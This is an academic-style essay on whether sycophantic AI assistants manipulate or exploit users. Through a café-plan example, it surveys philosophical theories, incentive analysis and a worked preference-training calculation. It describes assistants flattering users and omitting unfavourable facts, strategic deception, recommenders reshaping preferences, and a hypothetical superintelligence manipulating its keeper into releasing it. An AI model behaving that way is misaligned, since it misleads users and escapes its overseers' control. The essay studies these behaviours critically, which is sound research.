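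For beliefs, we can express the test as a fraction. Let $p_0$ be the hearer's estimate before the conversation, $p_1$ her estimate afterwards, and $p_c$ the estimate she would reach if she saw the weakness and corrected for it accurately. The share of the change that depended on the weakness is

$$\frac{p_1 - p_c}{p_1 - p_0}$$

If the whole change survives correction, the share is 0. If none of it survives, the share is 1.

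Suppose the accountant's figures lower the woman's estimate from 50% to 30%. A friend reminds her that she is taking the figures on trust. She considers the accountant's record, finds it good, and stays at 30%, so the share is 0. The correction has to be accurate. If she responded by ignoring the accountant altogether, she would be making a new mistake, which wouldn't show that the accountant had exploited her.

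A car salesman who dwells on a car's good points may not be exploiting the buyer. Buyers expect this and allow for it, so reminding them of it would change little. But suppose the salesman notices that a buyer wants to impress his brother-in-law, and talks only about how the car will look in the driveway. This may be exploitative, because the buyer might lose interest if he realized what the salesman was doing.

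The café reply mostly fails this test. Suppose the woman learns that the assistant would have praised almost any plan, and that she is slow to question good news. She still knows that the street is busy and that a competitor has closed, so her estimate might fall from 70% to 55% rather than to the original 50%. Then 15 of the 20 percentage points, or 75% of the change, depended on her not allowing for the assistant's tendency to praise. The 55% is illustrative, and a real figure would have to come from an experiment.

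The test has some gaps. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) discusses people who argue for something they believe to be true and justified, but deliberately leave out a true fact because they think it would mislead the listener. A car salesman might leave out an old recall that the manufacturer has fully dealt with, because he knows nervous buyers worry too much about recalls. If the buyer learned of the recall and gave it the right weight, she would still want the car, so the salesman passes the test even though she might resent what he did. The café reply is different because the missing facts deserved as much weight as the ones on the list.

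The test also fails to identify the water seller's offer as exploitative. The hiker knows she is thirsty, but knowing it doesn't make her less thirsty, so she would still pay $1,000. The seller exploits her need for water, and the test detects only flaws in how someone thinks or decides.

Finally, we need to know what counts as a weakness, which is fairly easy to decide for beliefs but harder for choices. The woman's hope is a weakness if it raises her estimate of the café's chances, since hoping for success doesn't make it more likely. But if she opens the café partly because she would love to run one, her hope may be a good reason.

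### Who gains when an assistant flatters?

The company that runs the assistant is the most obvious beneficiary. It may get a good rating that it can use for training, or a customer who keeps paying. Each reply brings in very little, but a popular assistant gives an enormous number of them. Flattery can also hurt the company, as when OpenAI had to withdraw an over-agreeable version of ChatGPT. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that people who gain unfairly from someone have still exploited that person, even if a loss they didn't foresee later outweighs the gain. It is less clear whether someone who tries to gain but never does, such as a sweatshop owner whose products turn out to be worthless, has exploited anyone.

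The user gains too, at least in the short run. The woman enjoyed the praise and learned some true things about her street.

A training score is less plausible as a benefit, because a high score does the model no good unless the model has interests of its own, which is disputed. The score may also not exist when the woman asks her question. Developers calculate rewards during training, and only the habits those rewards produced may remain in the finished assistant.

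Suppose the woman had instead run a free model on her own laptop, without sending any ratings or data back to its makers. It could have given her the same reply and raised her estimate to the same 70%, but nobody would have gained a rating or a customer. The reply could therefore be just as manipulative as the company's without being exploitative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar distinction in medicine. Senior staff who insult medical students abuse them but probably don't exploit them, because nobody gains, while hospitals that make junior doctors work long hours for low pay may be exploiting them.

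### Which theories apply?

In *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, Graff (2025) argues that standard accounts of manipulation assume a manipulative intention or attitude, and that we often can't find one when algorithms choose what people see online. Exploitation may be easier to establish in such cases, because several theories of it focus on gain and unfairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a society can exploit people unintentionally. For example, when American women could not enter law or medicine, many became teachers, and schools benefited from unusually able staff.

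Wertheimer's theory applies to the company's reply about the café if the woman was owed a balanced answer. Wood's applies if the company used her by taking advantage of her wish for good news. This is most plausible if the company trains on her rating, because it then uses her judgement as well as her money. The case also fits Goodin's general account, although it doesn't meet his conditions for exploitable dependence.

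Benjamin Ferguson (2020) adds that an exploiter must not just gain unfairly but also believe, or be someone who should have believed, that the gain wrongs the other person. A company that had never heard of sycophancy might escape this charge, but a company that has published warnings about it would find that harder, even though nobody there saw the woman's question.

Some theories don't fit the case at all. Hillel Steiner thinks exploitation depends on an earlier injustice that lets one side gain more and the other less. No such injustice explains why the woman was hopeful about her café. Nicholas Vrousalis thinks exploiters enrich themselves by dominating people, which means getting them to act because of the exploiter's power over them. The woman believed the assistant, but not because it had power over her.

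Ruth Sample's theory fits companion apps better than it fits the café. She argues that exploiters treat other people's unmet basic needs as a chance to profit, and company may be a basic need, unlike advice about a café. *Exploitation and Disadvantage* (2015) objects to both Sample and Goodin that some people will take risks and leave others to deal with the consequences if we must never take advantage of people's vulnerability, however it arose. This objection seems weak here because it is hard to see what anyone could gain by making herself easier to flatter.

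In structural theories, exploitation can depend on conditions outside a single conversation. Maeve McKeown describes exploitation as structural when social systems limit the options of disadvantaged groups in ways that benefit more powerful ones. For Gabriel Wollner, a structure is exploitative when someone's position in it means she can maximise her revenue only by taking unfair advantage of others. AI companies could be in this position if users leave frank assistants for flattering ones, and replacing one company's managers might not change much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that the structure itself gains nothing. It creates the conditions in which people or companies can gain.

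John Roemer's theory doesn't require us to pair each victim with an exploiter. In his account, a group is exploited if it would be better off withdrawing from society with a specified share of resources, everyone else would be worse off without it, and everyone else dominates it. Users who stopped using AI assistants would often be worse off, so they don't seem exploited if they can withdraw only with what they already own. They might count as exploited if they could withdraw with an equal share of all property, including the data centres.

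Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, takes a similar approach to manipulation by focusing on the person affected. He argues that someone's behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way, whatever caused the injustice. Klenk thinks Othello's beliefs would have been just as manipulated if a robot, rather than Iago, had deceived him. On this view, we might be able to say that the woman was manipulated without finding a manipulator. On most theories of exploitation, we would still need to find someone who gained to say that she was exploited.

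### Can a company exploit someone who enjoys the flattery?

In a scene that Greenspan discusses, Tom Sawyer has to whitewash a fence and pretends to enjoy it. His friends believe him, and they give him small treasures for the chance to do the work themselves. Nobody is harmed, and the friends seem to have a good time. Even so, Tom gets the treasures and a free afternoon by misleading them. Their enjoyment makes this less serious, but it doesn't show that he treated them fairly.

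Some philosophers have defended exploitation that benefits both sides with the non-worseness claim. It holds that if you have a right not to deal with someone at all, then dealing with them can't be worse than leaving them alone, as long as you both benefit, you both consent and nobody else suffers. No company is obliged to offer an AI assistant, so by this argument, offering a flattering one that people enjoy can't be worse than offering nothing.

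Most theorists of exploitation doubt the claim. Even if it is true, the café case may not meet its conditions. The woman might not benefit overall if the reply leads her to sign a longer lease. She also agreed to hear an opinion, which is different from agreeing to hear only the good news.

People can also agree to receive one-sided information. A man who has just been turned down for a job might ask an AI assistant to cheer him up by listing everything good about his CV. He knows the list will be one-sided, so he doesn't take it as a fair assessment of his chances. The company behind the assistant gets a satisfied customer, but he got what he asked for, so it is hard to see how the company exploited him.

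A harder case to judge is someone who enjoys flattery, knows that assistants tend to provide it, and still leaves each conversation a little too confident. Her pleasure is a real benefit, but it is also partly why she doesn't look for a second opinion.

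## Can there be manipulation that nobody intends?

The woman with the café was exploited only if somebody gained, and the company probably did. Most definitions of manipulation instead require intent. Nobody at the company wanted her to overrate the café's chances, and the assistant may have no intentions at all.

Current definitions differ on whether manipulation must be intended. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a paper on testing AI models, defines manipulation as influencing people by "deliberately circumventing or depreciating their capacity to reason". It cites Michael Klenk in support, although Klenk has argued for years that manipulation need not be deliberate. If we took "deliberately" literally, testers would have to establish what a model was trying to do before they could count any of its replies as manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report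 2026* requires that the influence serve a goal and that the person influenced lack full awareness or understanding, but it leaves open what counts as having a goal.

Philosophers disagree about what mental capacities a manipulator needs. Some think only a moral agent can manipulate. Others would judge whether a statement is manipulative purely by its effect on people, regardless of who or what produced it.

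### Only an agent can manipulate

In a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), Sven Nyholm defends the view that only a moral agent can be manipulative. He starts from Marcia Baron, who in 2003 described three main kinds of manipulation: deceiving people, pressuring them, and playing on their emotions, needs or weaknesses. Baron regards manipulativeness as the vice of trying too hard to control what others do. We hold people responsible for their vices, so it seems that having one requires moral agency. Nyholm is willing to call a self-driving car a simple kind of agent, because it can find its own way. But it can't act on moral reasons or answer for ignoring them, and he thinks the same is true of every current technology.

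Nyholm finds two weaker claims plausible, rather than concluding that machines are mere tools people use to manipulate one another. The first is that a machine can influence people in a "manipulation-like" way, much as a social robot can behave in an emotion-like way without feeling anything. A sex robot designed to seem in love with its owner might deceive him and play on his loneliness, as human manipulators do. The second is that a machine can be part of a human-machine team that manipulates someone. The machine may do most of the team's work, but people design, monitor and update it, and decide whether to keep using it.

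The café reply was manipulation-like because it led the woman to see her plan in a flattering light. It is harder to say that a team manipulated her, because in Nyholm's account the team pursues its human members' goals, and the people at the company wanted satisfied customers, not overconfident ones. The idea of a team better fits an online shop whose managers want impulsive purchases and whose software finds ways to get them.

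Whether a "manipulation-like" influence is any better than manipulation depends on why manipulation is wrong. A machine can harm someone even though it can't treat her as a tool, so its influence may be just as bad if manipulation is wrong because of the harm it does.

### Recklessness and hidden motives

Even between people, manipulation may not take much planning. In a 2014 essay, Baron argued that a manipulator needs only "a combination of intent and recklessness". Manipulators intend to get the other person to do what they want, and are reckless about how they do it. They don't have to think of their behavior as manipulation, and they may not even be aware of what they want.

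Kate Manne (2014) gives the example of Joan, whose relatives pay her less attention than she thinks they should. Joan sends them extravagant gifts, which make them feel guilty. She has no conscious wish to do this, but her gifts still seem manipulative. Manne suggests that Joan may have an unconscious intention or some other kind of motive. She also discusses Neal, a character in a David Foster Wallace story, who tries hard not to manipulate people and does it anyway.

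Someone who thinks that manipulation must be conscious can deny that Joan and Neal are manipulators, but then has difficulty describing people who manipulate others out of habit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that clinicians regard manipulative behaviour as typical of certain personality disorders, and that it would be strange if a theory implied that people who have them couldn't act manipulatively.

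Joan and Neal have minds and act from motives. The software may have neither, but the company has people with aims. The company wanted the woman to like the reply and come back. If it trained the assistant on users' ratings without checking which kinds of reply earned them, it was arguably reckless about how the assistant would win her approval. The company may therefore have manipulated her in Baron's sense, even though nobody there wanted her to misjudge anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a similar option, on which an algorithm is manipulative if its designer took too little care to keep it from influencing people in manipulative ways.

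Under this option, oddly, one reply can be manipulative while an identical one is not. Suppose two companies' assistants give the woman the same reply. One company spent months testing for flattery but missed this kind, while the other never tested at all. Only the second company was reckless, so only its assistant's reply was manipulative. The difference may matter a great deal for blame, and the law similarly distinguishes recklessness from accident. But it seems to have little to do with what happened to the woman, who read the same words and ended up at the same 70% in both cases.

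The assistant itself may not count as reckless, because Baron's manipulator shows *insufficient* concern for the other person as an agent. A rock shows no concern for anyone, but we don't call its concern insufficient, because nobody expects more from a rock. Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson raise this point in their chapter *Manipulative machines* and suggest that a machine would have to be under some requirement to show concern before it could fall short.

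### When a function is enough

Pepp and colleagues prefer to define manipulation without referring to the manipulator's state of mind. They imagine a superintelligent machine that only answers questions and that its makers keep isolated for safety. Its very human way of talking makes its keeper so attached to it that she sets it free. Most people would call this manipulation without first asking whether the machine had intentions.

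A definition of manipulation that mentions only the influence, and not the intent behind it, would include manipulation that nobody intends. Anne Barnhill, for example, defines manipulation as influence that makes someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for those states. But such a definition also covers cases that nobody would call manipulation. In one case, Jane is superstitious about cracks in the pavement and mistakes a thin streak of mud for one. The mud gives her a false belief, a pointless desire to step around it and a moment of groundless fear. In another, Daniel, who recently left a relationship that revolved around heavy drinking, sees a stranger who looks like his former partner and longs to get drunk.

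Pepp and colleagues therefore add a condition. A thing's behaviour or features count as manipulation only if they are there partly because they tend to influence people in the relevant way. This rules out the mud and the stranger, since the mud doesn't lie on the pavement because it frightens people, and the stranger doesn't have that face because it makes Daniel want a drink. Joan still counts as a manipulator, since she gives extravagant gifts partly because they make neglectful relatives feel guilty.

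Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a short version of the argument, applies this condition to an imaginary case in which an Instagram engineer builds an algorithm to show people videos and advertisements that interest them. The algorithm measures interest by viewing time and clicks. After some training, it shows users of all kinds extreme right-wing videos that call for insurrection, next to advertisements for guns. Some users like the videos and others are horrified, but both groups keep watching. The engineer did not expect this or intend to manipulate anyone. The algorithm still meets the condition, because it shows these videos on the basis that they get people to watch more than they would have rationally chosen to.

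It is less clear whether the café reply meets the condition, because not every effect of a thing helps to explain why it exists. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because of the pumping. The café reply both pleased the woman and raised her estimate, and training favoured replies like it because they pleased people. If people were pleased because the replies made them more confident, then the effect on confidence helps to explain the reply. If they just enjoyed the praise, the effect on confidence was more of a side effect, like the thumping.

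Researchers could help separate these explanations by asking people to choose between two equally warm replies, one of which raises people's confidence in their own plans more than the other. If people consistently preferred that reply, it would be evidence that training on their choices favours the increase in confidence itself.

If they preferred the praise for its own sake, training favoured the reply for its effect on her feelings, and her overconfidence was a by-product. The reply might still count as manipulation of a different kind, because Barnhill's ideals apply to emotions as well as beliefs, and someone can be more pleased with a plan than it deserves.

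Pepp and colleagues don't insist that their condition captures what people already mean by "manipulation", and they doubt that everyone has a single concept in mind. Talk of manipulative machines may only be a useful way of speaking, as when we say that a crime scene "suggests" a struggle without thinking that the scene intends anything. Or perhaps we should choose the concept that would be most useful to us, an approach they take from the philosopher Sally Haslanger and find the most promising. If we want the concept to help prevent harm, it should pick out sources that will keep producing bad influence, unlike a streak of mud that frightens one person once. A concept that doesn't require intentions would also let regulators act on a machine's influence without proving what anyone intended.

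### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's indifference view, set out in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), also relies on functions, but it focuses on why the influencer used one method rather than another.

The first step is to check that the influence has a purpose. You shout "Hold the door!", for instance, because you want someone to hold it. Klenk interprets purpose broadly, so an influence can have one even if no particular person intended it. For example, a website that makes subscriptions hard to cancel has the function of keeping subscribers, and a recommendation algorithm has the function of keeping people watching. This step rules out the mud, which has no function.

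The second step is to ask what explains the choice of method. According to Klenk, a purposeful influence is manipulative if the aim of revealing reasons does not explain the method. Someone who wants to persuade you chooses a method because it will show you your reasons, while a manipulator chooses whatever works, whether or not it shows you any. For example, YouTube's "watch next" system might recommend an extremist video because it will hold a viewer's attention, regardless of whether the viewer has any reason to watch it.

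Klenk used to call this feature carelessness, but he found that the word made people think of lazy manipulators, and many manipulators plan carefully. His 2022 chapter compares manipulation with bullshit, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of the word. Unlike a liar, who wants you to believe something false, a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Klenk's manipulator similarly doesn't care whether you see good reasons, as long as you do what the manipulator wants.

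To apply the indifference view, Klenk suggests comparing the method the influencer used with the one they would have used to reveal reasons. An adviser trying to show the woman her reasons would have mentioned the unfavourable facts, so the café reply is manipulative on this view. We can reach this verdict without knowing whether training favoured the reply for its praise or for its effect on her confidence, which we would need to know under Pepp and colleagues' condition.

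The comparison gives a less certain result if people prefer balanced answers and the assistant learns to give them. A reply designed to reveal reasons would then look just like the one she received. But the second step concerns why the assistant gave that reply, and it did so because balanced answers are popular. Klenk agrees with Gorin that a politician who argues soundly only to win votes is still manipulating the voters. Whether the assistant is also manipulating may depend on why people liked the balanced answers. If they liked them for setting out the reasons on both sides, then revealing reasons is indirectly part of the explanation. Developers can also reward accuracy directly, so in practice a system's indifference could be a matter of degree.

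### Deception in animals

Biologists describe some animals as deceptive without attributing intentions to them. An opossum that feigns death can fool a predator, and we can explain this behavior by how it helped earlier opossums survive.

William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki gave a definition of this kind in their 2005 work on animal communication, and Zachary Kenton and colleagues adapted it for AI in 2021. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, quotes the adapted version, which has three parts. First, a receiver registers something from a signaller, which can include the withholding of a signal. Second, the receiver responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if the signal meant that something was true. Third, that thing is not true. In the opossum's case, the predator registers a limp body and responds as it would to a dead animal. This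 response benefits the opossum, which is alive.

The café reply fits this pattern well. The woman saw a list of good news with no bad news and concluded that there was no serious bad news, which would have been sensible if a careful human adviser had written the reply. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, argues that chatbots invite this kind of reaction because their output resembles human expression so closely that people tend to treat it as coming from an agent, even when they don't believe that the system understands anything.

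The parallel is weaker when we ask who benefits. An opossum benefits by staying alive, but it is unclear what would benefit an assistant. Kenton and colleagues suggest looking at the objective its developers trained it on, or at the goals we can infer from its behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Tarsney thinks the training objective is too narrow a standard, and that inferring goals brings back most of the difficulty of deciding what an AI system prefers.

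Another difference is that nobody chose the opossum's behaviour, but developers choose what to reward in an assistant and can change it when they see the results. A functional explanation of the assistant's behaviour therefore still has to include people's decisions. Biologists also call an animal deceptive without meaning to criticise it, whereas calling an assistant manipulative usually is a criticism. The biology shows that a signal can systematically mislead without a mind behind it, but this doesn't settle whether that criticism is fair.

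### Acting as if it had a goal

An animal may feign death just by reflex, but a language model can write a different reply for every user. Some definitions are therefore based on signs that a system is steering people, and do not require it to have a human-like mind. Carroll and colleagues, quoted by Tarsney, propose that a system manipulates when it acts "as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a human" intentionally and covertly.

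They compare possible definitions along four axes, which we can apply to the café:

- Incentive: would changing the person raise the system's reward in training? This is likely here, if her higher confidence made her like the reply more. Researchers can use diagrams of cause and effect to look for such incentives.
- Intent: does the system behave as though it were reasoning or planning about how to bring the change about? One reply can't tell us.
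- Covertness: how far is the person unaware of how the system is trying to change her? The woman could see the praise but not the omissions.
- Harm: is the person worse off than she would otherwise have been? She was, if the missing facts would have kept her estimate at 50%.

Carroll and colleagues worry that a definition without intent would include too much. During training, systems often try behaviour more or less at random. If one of these attempts happens to be covert and harmful, and the system had an incentive for it, a definition that used only the other three axes would count it as manipulation, even though the system did it by accident and may never do it again.

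They also deny that all intentional influence is manipulation. A tutoring program that puts maths exercises in the best order for learning has an incentive to change what its students believe, and it would be useless if it didn't. Students may also have asked for this kind of influence.

The covertness and harm axes are controversial too. Carroll and colleagues call an influence persuasion if a person knows about it and agrees to it, and coercion if the person knows about it but doesn't agree. Tarsney disagrees, because an advertisement can manipulate people who know they are looking at one. To measure harm, researchers have to decide what the person would have believed without the system, and which changes of mind are for the worse. People disagree about that, especially in politics.

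Tarsney has a further objection to "as if" definitions. A system might push its users in a consistent direction even though its behaviour as a whole doesn't seem to pursue anything. For example, an assistant might praise every business plan, be needlessly harsh about poetry and show no discernible pattern elsewhere. It would be hard to name an incentive that this assistant seems to be pursuing, but it would still leave people too confident in their business plans.

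Leonard Dung (2025) defines deception in a way that requires very little of the system. Thormann quotes and discusses the definition in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*. Under it, a system is capable of deception if it can cause false beliefs and does so because those beliefs serve its goals. A system has a goal, in Dung's sense, if describing it as having that goal helps explain or predict what it does. An assistant that flatters users could easily qualify, because describing it as seeking good ratings may help explain its behavior, and users who wrongly believe they are right may give better ratings.

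Thormann thinks serious deception takes more than this, and proposes simplified versions of beliefs and desires, called g-beliefs and g-desires. These internal states work together to produce behaviour, and we can vary them separately. A thermostat has them in a very limited form. It registers the current temperature and has a target, and a change in either can change what it does. An animal's alarm call would not be evidence of g-beliefs and g-desires if the animal always gave the same call in response to the same predator.

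To deceive someone strategically, in Thormann's sense, a system must mislead them, represent a claim as false, have a g-desire that they believe the claim, and represent its own behaviour as a way to achieve this. The café reply would qualify only if the assistant registered that the plan had serious problems and left them out to make the woman confident.

Thormann compares sycophancy to the opossum's behavior. A model may agree with people simply because disagreement earned bad ratings in training. In that case, its agreement is a conditioned response rather than an attempt to make anyone believe anything. But if a model adjusted its flattery to what each listener was inclined to believe, Thormann would be willing to call the flattery strategic. Such a system is also more dangerous, because it can adapt when one approach fails.

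Researchers can look for some of these states inside a model. In one common method, they feed a model true and false statements, record its internal activity, and train a second program to tell from this activity which statements are true. If the program succeeds, the patterns it relies on may be something like the model's beliefs, though philosophers disagree about how far they meet the requirements for belief. This method might show whether the assistant represented the café's problems as real when it left them out, but that alone would not show that it did so for the sake of the woman's confidence.

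The café reply could fail Thormann's test and still be manipulative, because the test covers only strategic deception. An opossum playing dead also fails the test if its response is a fixed reflex, yet predators still walk away from a live animal.

### Judging a reply by its effects

The only thing Tarsney's own definitions mention about the system is what it says. He thinks we should hold AI to stricter standards than we hold one another. We tolerate some exaggeration from lawyers and advertisers because we have learned to expect it, and because no human is vastly better at persuasion than everyone else. AI systems can produce far more persuasive material, tailor it to each reader, and win enough trust to make readers less careful.

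He wants a standard that also applies to misleading truths, such as when a news channel accurately reports crime after crime by members of a certain group to suggest that the group is unusually criminal. He also doesn't want developers or regulators to decide what people ought to believe. His standard is therefore what the person herself would endorse under semi-ideal conditions, that is, after she has been shown all the available relevant information and has had adequate time to think.

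These conditions are only semi-ideal because they don't make the person omniscient or perfectly rational. "Available" information is whatever humanity has, such as records on the public internet, and Tarsney doesn't assume that the person draws the right conclusions from it. The advantage is that researchers could put real people in roughly these conditions and see what they come to believe.

In Tarsney's sense, a statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move the listener's beliefs further from what she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. It is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move her behaviour further from what she would endorse under those conditions. So Tarsney's "deceptive" covers much of what we have been calling epistemic manipulation.

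Suppose that the woman starts at 50%, and that after seeing all the evidence and thinking it over she would endorse an estimate of 30%. If $p_0$ is her estimate before the reply, $p_1$ her estimate afterwards and $q$ the estimate she would endorse, the reply is deceptive when

$$|p_1 - q| > |p_0 - q|$$

Before any reply, she is 20 percentage points from the estimate she would endorse. The table shows how three replies would change this distance.

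| Reply | Her estimate afterwards | Distance from 30% | Deceptive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided praise | 70% | 40 points | Yes |
| A balanced account | 35% | 5 points | No |
| A frightening list of failed cafés | 5% | 25 points | Yes |

The frightening reply moves her in the right direction but too far. Any reply that leaves her between 10% and 50% is not deceptive under this definition. If the full evidence would have left her at 50%, the praise would still be deceptive, because it would move her 20 points away from where she already was. The definition concerns what a statement *tends* to do, so the reaction of one unusually gullible or suspicious listener wouldn't determine whether it is deceptive.

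Whether the praise is also manipulative depends on what she does. Suppose it leads her to sign a five-year lease when she would otherwise have signed for one year. The reply is manipulative if it tends to have this effect and she would regard the longer lease as worse for her under semi-ideal conditions. If she would have signed the five-year lease anyway, the reply was deceptive but did not manipulate her choice.

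Under this test, a false claim can be deceptive about one question but not another. Suppose the assistant invents a statistic, that four out of five cafés on her street have closed within a year, and her estimate of her own café's chances falls to 35%. This brings her closer to the estimate she would endorse, so the claim is not deceptive about her café's chances, although it is deceptive about how many cafés have closed. An evaluator who asked her only about her own café would miss the deception.

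A more troubling case of flattery is a woman who hopes so strongly for success that she would still endorse a 70% estimate after reading all the evidence and thinking for a month. The one-sided reply leads her to the same estimate, so it passes. Tarsney uses the user's own standard because the alternative would in effect let developers promote their own beliefs and values. But that standard may fail to protect the people most receptive to flattery.

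The test also takes a lot of work to apply. Researchers would have to measure what people believe before they see a reply, after they see it, and again once they have studied the question properly, and repeat this for many people and many questions. Tarsney estimates that evaluating a single model would take at least thousands of hours of work, and companies can easily produce new versions. He therefore suggests training other AI systems to detect misleading statements and supply the missing context.

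In 2021, Owain Evans and colleagues proposed an easier check, in which a user asks the assistant whether she would change her mind if she researched the subject for a day. Tarsney thinks this is useful, but points out that an unwary user may not ask and that a capable system might mislead her without saying anything false.

### Honest mistakes and ordinary products

Definitions that don't require intention risk counting too many things as manipulation. For example, if a balanced reply whose only error is the out-of-date rent figure tends to raise people's confidence from 50% to 70%, it is just as deceptive by Tarsney's test as the flattering reply.

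In an example from Thormann, Mary believes it is Tuesday when it is Monday because her phone shows the wrong date. John laughs at her for getting the day wrong, so she shows him the phone to stop him, and he comes to believe it is Tuesday too. Mary has misled John but hasn't deceived him, because she believed it herself. Thormann then imagines a language model that has learned from internet forums that there is a seahorse emoji, although none exists. When a user asks about it, the model says there is one and links to a forum post as evidence. This also looks like a mistake, but it is deceptive by Tarsney's definition, and by Dung's if the model has the goal of pleasing users and convincing them helps it do so. Dung agrees that when a system has beliefs, they matter more to whether it is deceiving anyone.

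Tarsney can reply that he is proposing a safety standard. A system that can persuade voters to support an authoritarian politician is dangerous, he writes, "regardless of what's going on inside its head". This is a good reason to measure effects. But developers still need to know what caused those effects, because they would fix an outdated rent figure by updating the data and fix flattery by changing what they reward in training.

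Pepp and colleagues' condition separates these cases. The rent figure was wrong because the data were old, not because it tended to mislead people. By Klenk's comparison, the mistake also seems not to be manipulation, since someone trying to reveal reasons might have relied on the same old data.

The indifference view has more trouble with ordinary products. Suppose a streaming service tests ten trailers for a film and keeps the one that gets the most people to watch. The trailer's function is to influence people, and the service chose it because it was effective, so on this view it seems to be manipulative. An assistant's friendly tone may be manipulative for the same reason, if developers kept it because people like it. Most of us would not object to either. Klenk calls it a key challenge to recognise manipulative behaviour without classifying generative AI systems too broadly as manipulative,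 and says that his view also needs a fuller account of what it takes to reveal reasons.

One possible repair is to count an indifferent reply as manipulative only if it leaves the listener with a worse grasp of her reasons than a reply aimed at revealing them would have. A friendly tone would then usually not count as manipulative, but the café reply still would. However, Klenk would have to give up his verdict on the vote-seeking politician, because voters who hear sound arguments do understand their reasons.

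We can use different definitions for different purposes. Tarsney's test suits a company that wants to know whether its assistant leaves people worse informed, provided it can afford the test. Baron's account is more useful for judging whether the company behaved badly. But to find out whether training on approval can by itself produce manipulation, we need a definition that doesn't assume a mind or count every error as manipulation. Pepp and colleagues' condition does this best. It lets us move from arguing about a word to investigating whether one-sided replies survive training because of how they affect readers.

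## How can a training target produce manipulation that no designer chose?

Suppose a company trains the café assistant to earn good ratings without considering how its replies affect users' confidence. Training may still favour replies that make users more confident. Whether it does depends on what leads people to give good ratings, and the size of the effect depends on how strongly the company trains the assistant.

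### Paths from a reply to a reward

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to study such questions. These diagrams have one node for the system's decision, one for its reward, and others for other relevant factors, with arrows from causes to effects. In the café case, the decision is which reply to give. The reply affects how much the woman enjoys the conversation and how confident she becomes, and both may affect her rating. The reply may also affect whether she signs a long lease, but she rates the reply before she signs, so no arrow runs from the lease to the rating.

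A system has an *instrumental control incentive* over something if influencing it is a means of getting reward. To test for one, we take the reply with the highest expected rating and ask whether that rating would change if the woman's confidence were what another reply would have produced, with everything else unchanged. Suppose the flattering reply gets 4.6 stars on average, but would get only 4.2 if the same praise had left her confidence at 50%. Then her extra confidence adds 0.4 stars, so the system has an incentive to produce it. If the praise would get 4.6 stars either way, her confidence is a side effect.

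Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an incentive to influence something if and only if it contains a path from the decision to the reward through that thing. Such a path runs through her confidence but not through the lease, so training on ratings gives the assistant no incentive to make her sign a long lease, even if its replies often have that result.

The theorem is more useful for ruling incentives out than for establishing them. A path shows that an incentive is possible, but not how strong it is or which way it points. If people gave the best ratings to replies that left them well informed, the path through the woman's beliefs would favour accuracy.

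### How far ahead the training counts

An assistant can flatter a user in one reply, but it takes many conversations to make her dependent on it. Training can reward this slower influence if it adds up a month of ratings, but not if it counts only the rating of the next reply. Researchers use the term "horizon" for the period over which training counts rewards.

A longer horizon can also make it worthwhile for a system to influence someone even when doing so lowers its reward at first. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a recommender that can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes them at first, so the system loses 100 points for the first one. But that one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one earns 100 points. If doing nothing earns 0, showing him conspiracy theories is worse than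 doing nothing over one step, equal over two, and better over three. The paper also proves that, in simple cases where a system can change someone's preferences permanently, doing so is the best strategy over a long enough horizon if the changed person would give more reward per step in the long run than the unchanged person could.

Short horizons aren't safe either. Training a system only on immediate clicks rewards clickbait, even though clickbait later loses users' trust. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

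Preference training has a similar problem even with a single reply, because people judge the reply after reading it. The woman is already at 70% when she gives her rating. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare standard RLHF to maximising the approval of the person as she is at the end, regardless of how the system influenced her. They warn that, without special measures, RLHF may teach a model to win raters over by "flattery, authoritativeness, or hiding information".

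### Incentives without manipulation, and the reverse

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll and colleagues note that a system may never act on an incentive to manipulate, because training can settle on a strategy that works fairly well and miss a better one. They also expect the incentive to be weak where a system has little power to change people.

Manipulation can also arise without any such incentive. Language models first learn by predicting text that people wrote, and some of that text is manipulative. A model trained on thousands of franchise brochures might praise the café and skip the risks before anyone had rated its replies. To predict what a system will do, we therefore need to know its training data as well as its target.

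Even when rewards shaped a behaviour, the finished system is not necessarily seeking them. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) uses a model's internal activity to distinguish several modes of sycophancy. The ordinary tuned model's activity was closer to the pattern for avoiding conflict than to the pattern for seeking approval.

### From a small preference to a large change

During preference training, developers usually reward the model for high-scoring replies and penalise it for moving away from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the formula for the best solution to this problem:

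$$\pi(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the starting model gives reply $y$, $\pi(y)$ is the probability after training, and $r(y)$ is the reward. $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The penalty has weight $\beta$, so a small $\beta$ lets training change the model a lot.

We can divide possible replies to the woman into two kinds: agreeing replies, which praise the plan and leave out its problems, and balanced replies. To keep the sums simple, we assume that replies of the same kind earn the same reward.

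1. Raters prefer the agreeing reply 62% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this gives it a reward lead of $\ln(0.62/0.38)$, or about 0.5.
2. With $\beta$ at 0.25, training multiplies the odds of an agreeing reply by $e^{0.5/0.25} = e^2$, or about 7.4.
3. The starting model agreed 40% of the time, which is odds of 40 to 60, or 0.67. Multiplying by 7.4 gives odds of about 4.9.
4. Odds of 4.9 to 1 mean that the trained model agrees 83% of the time.

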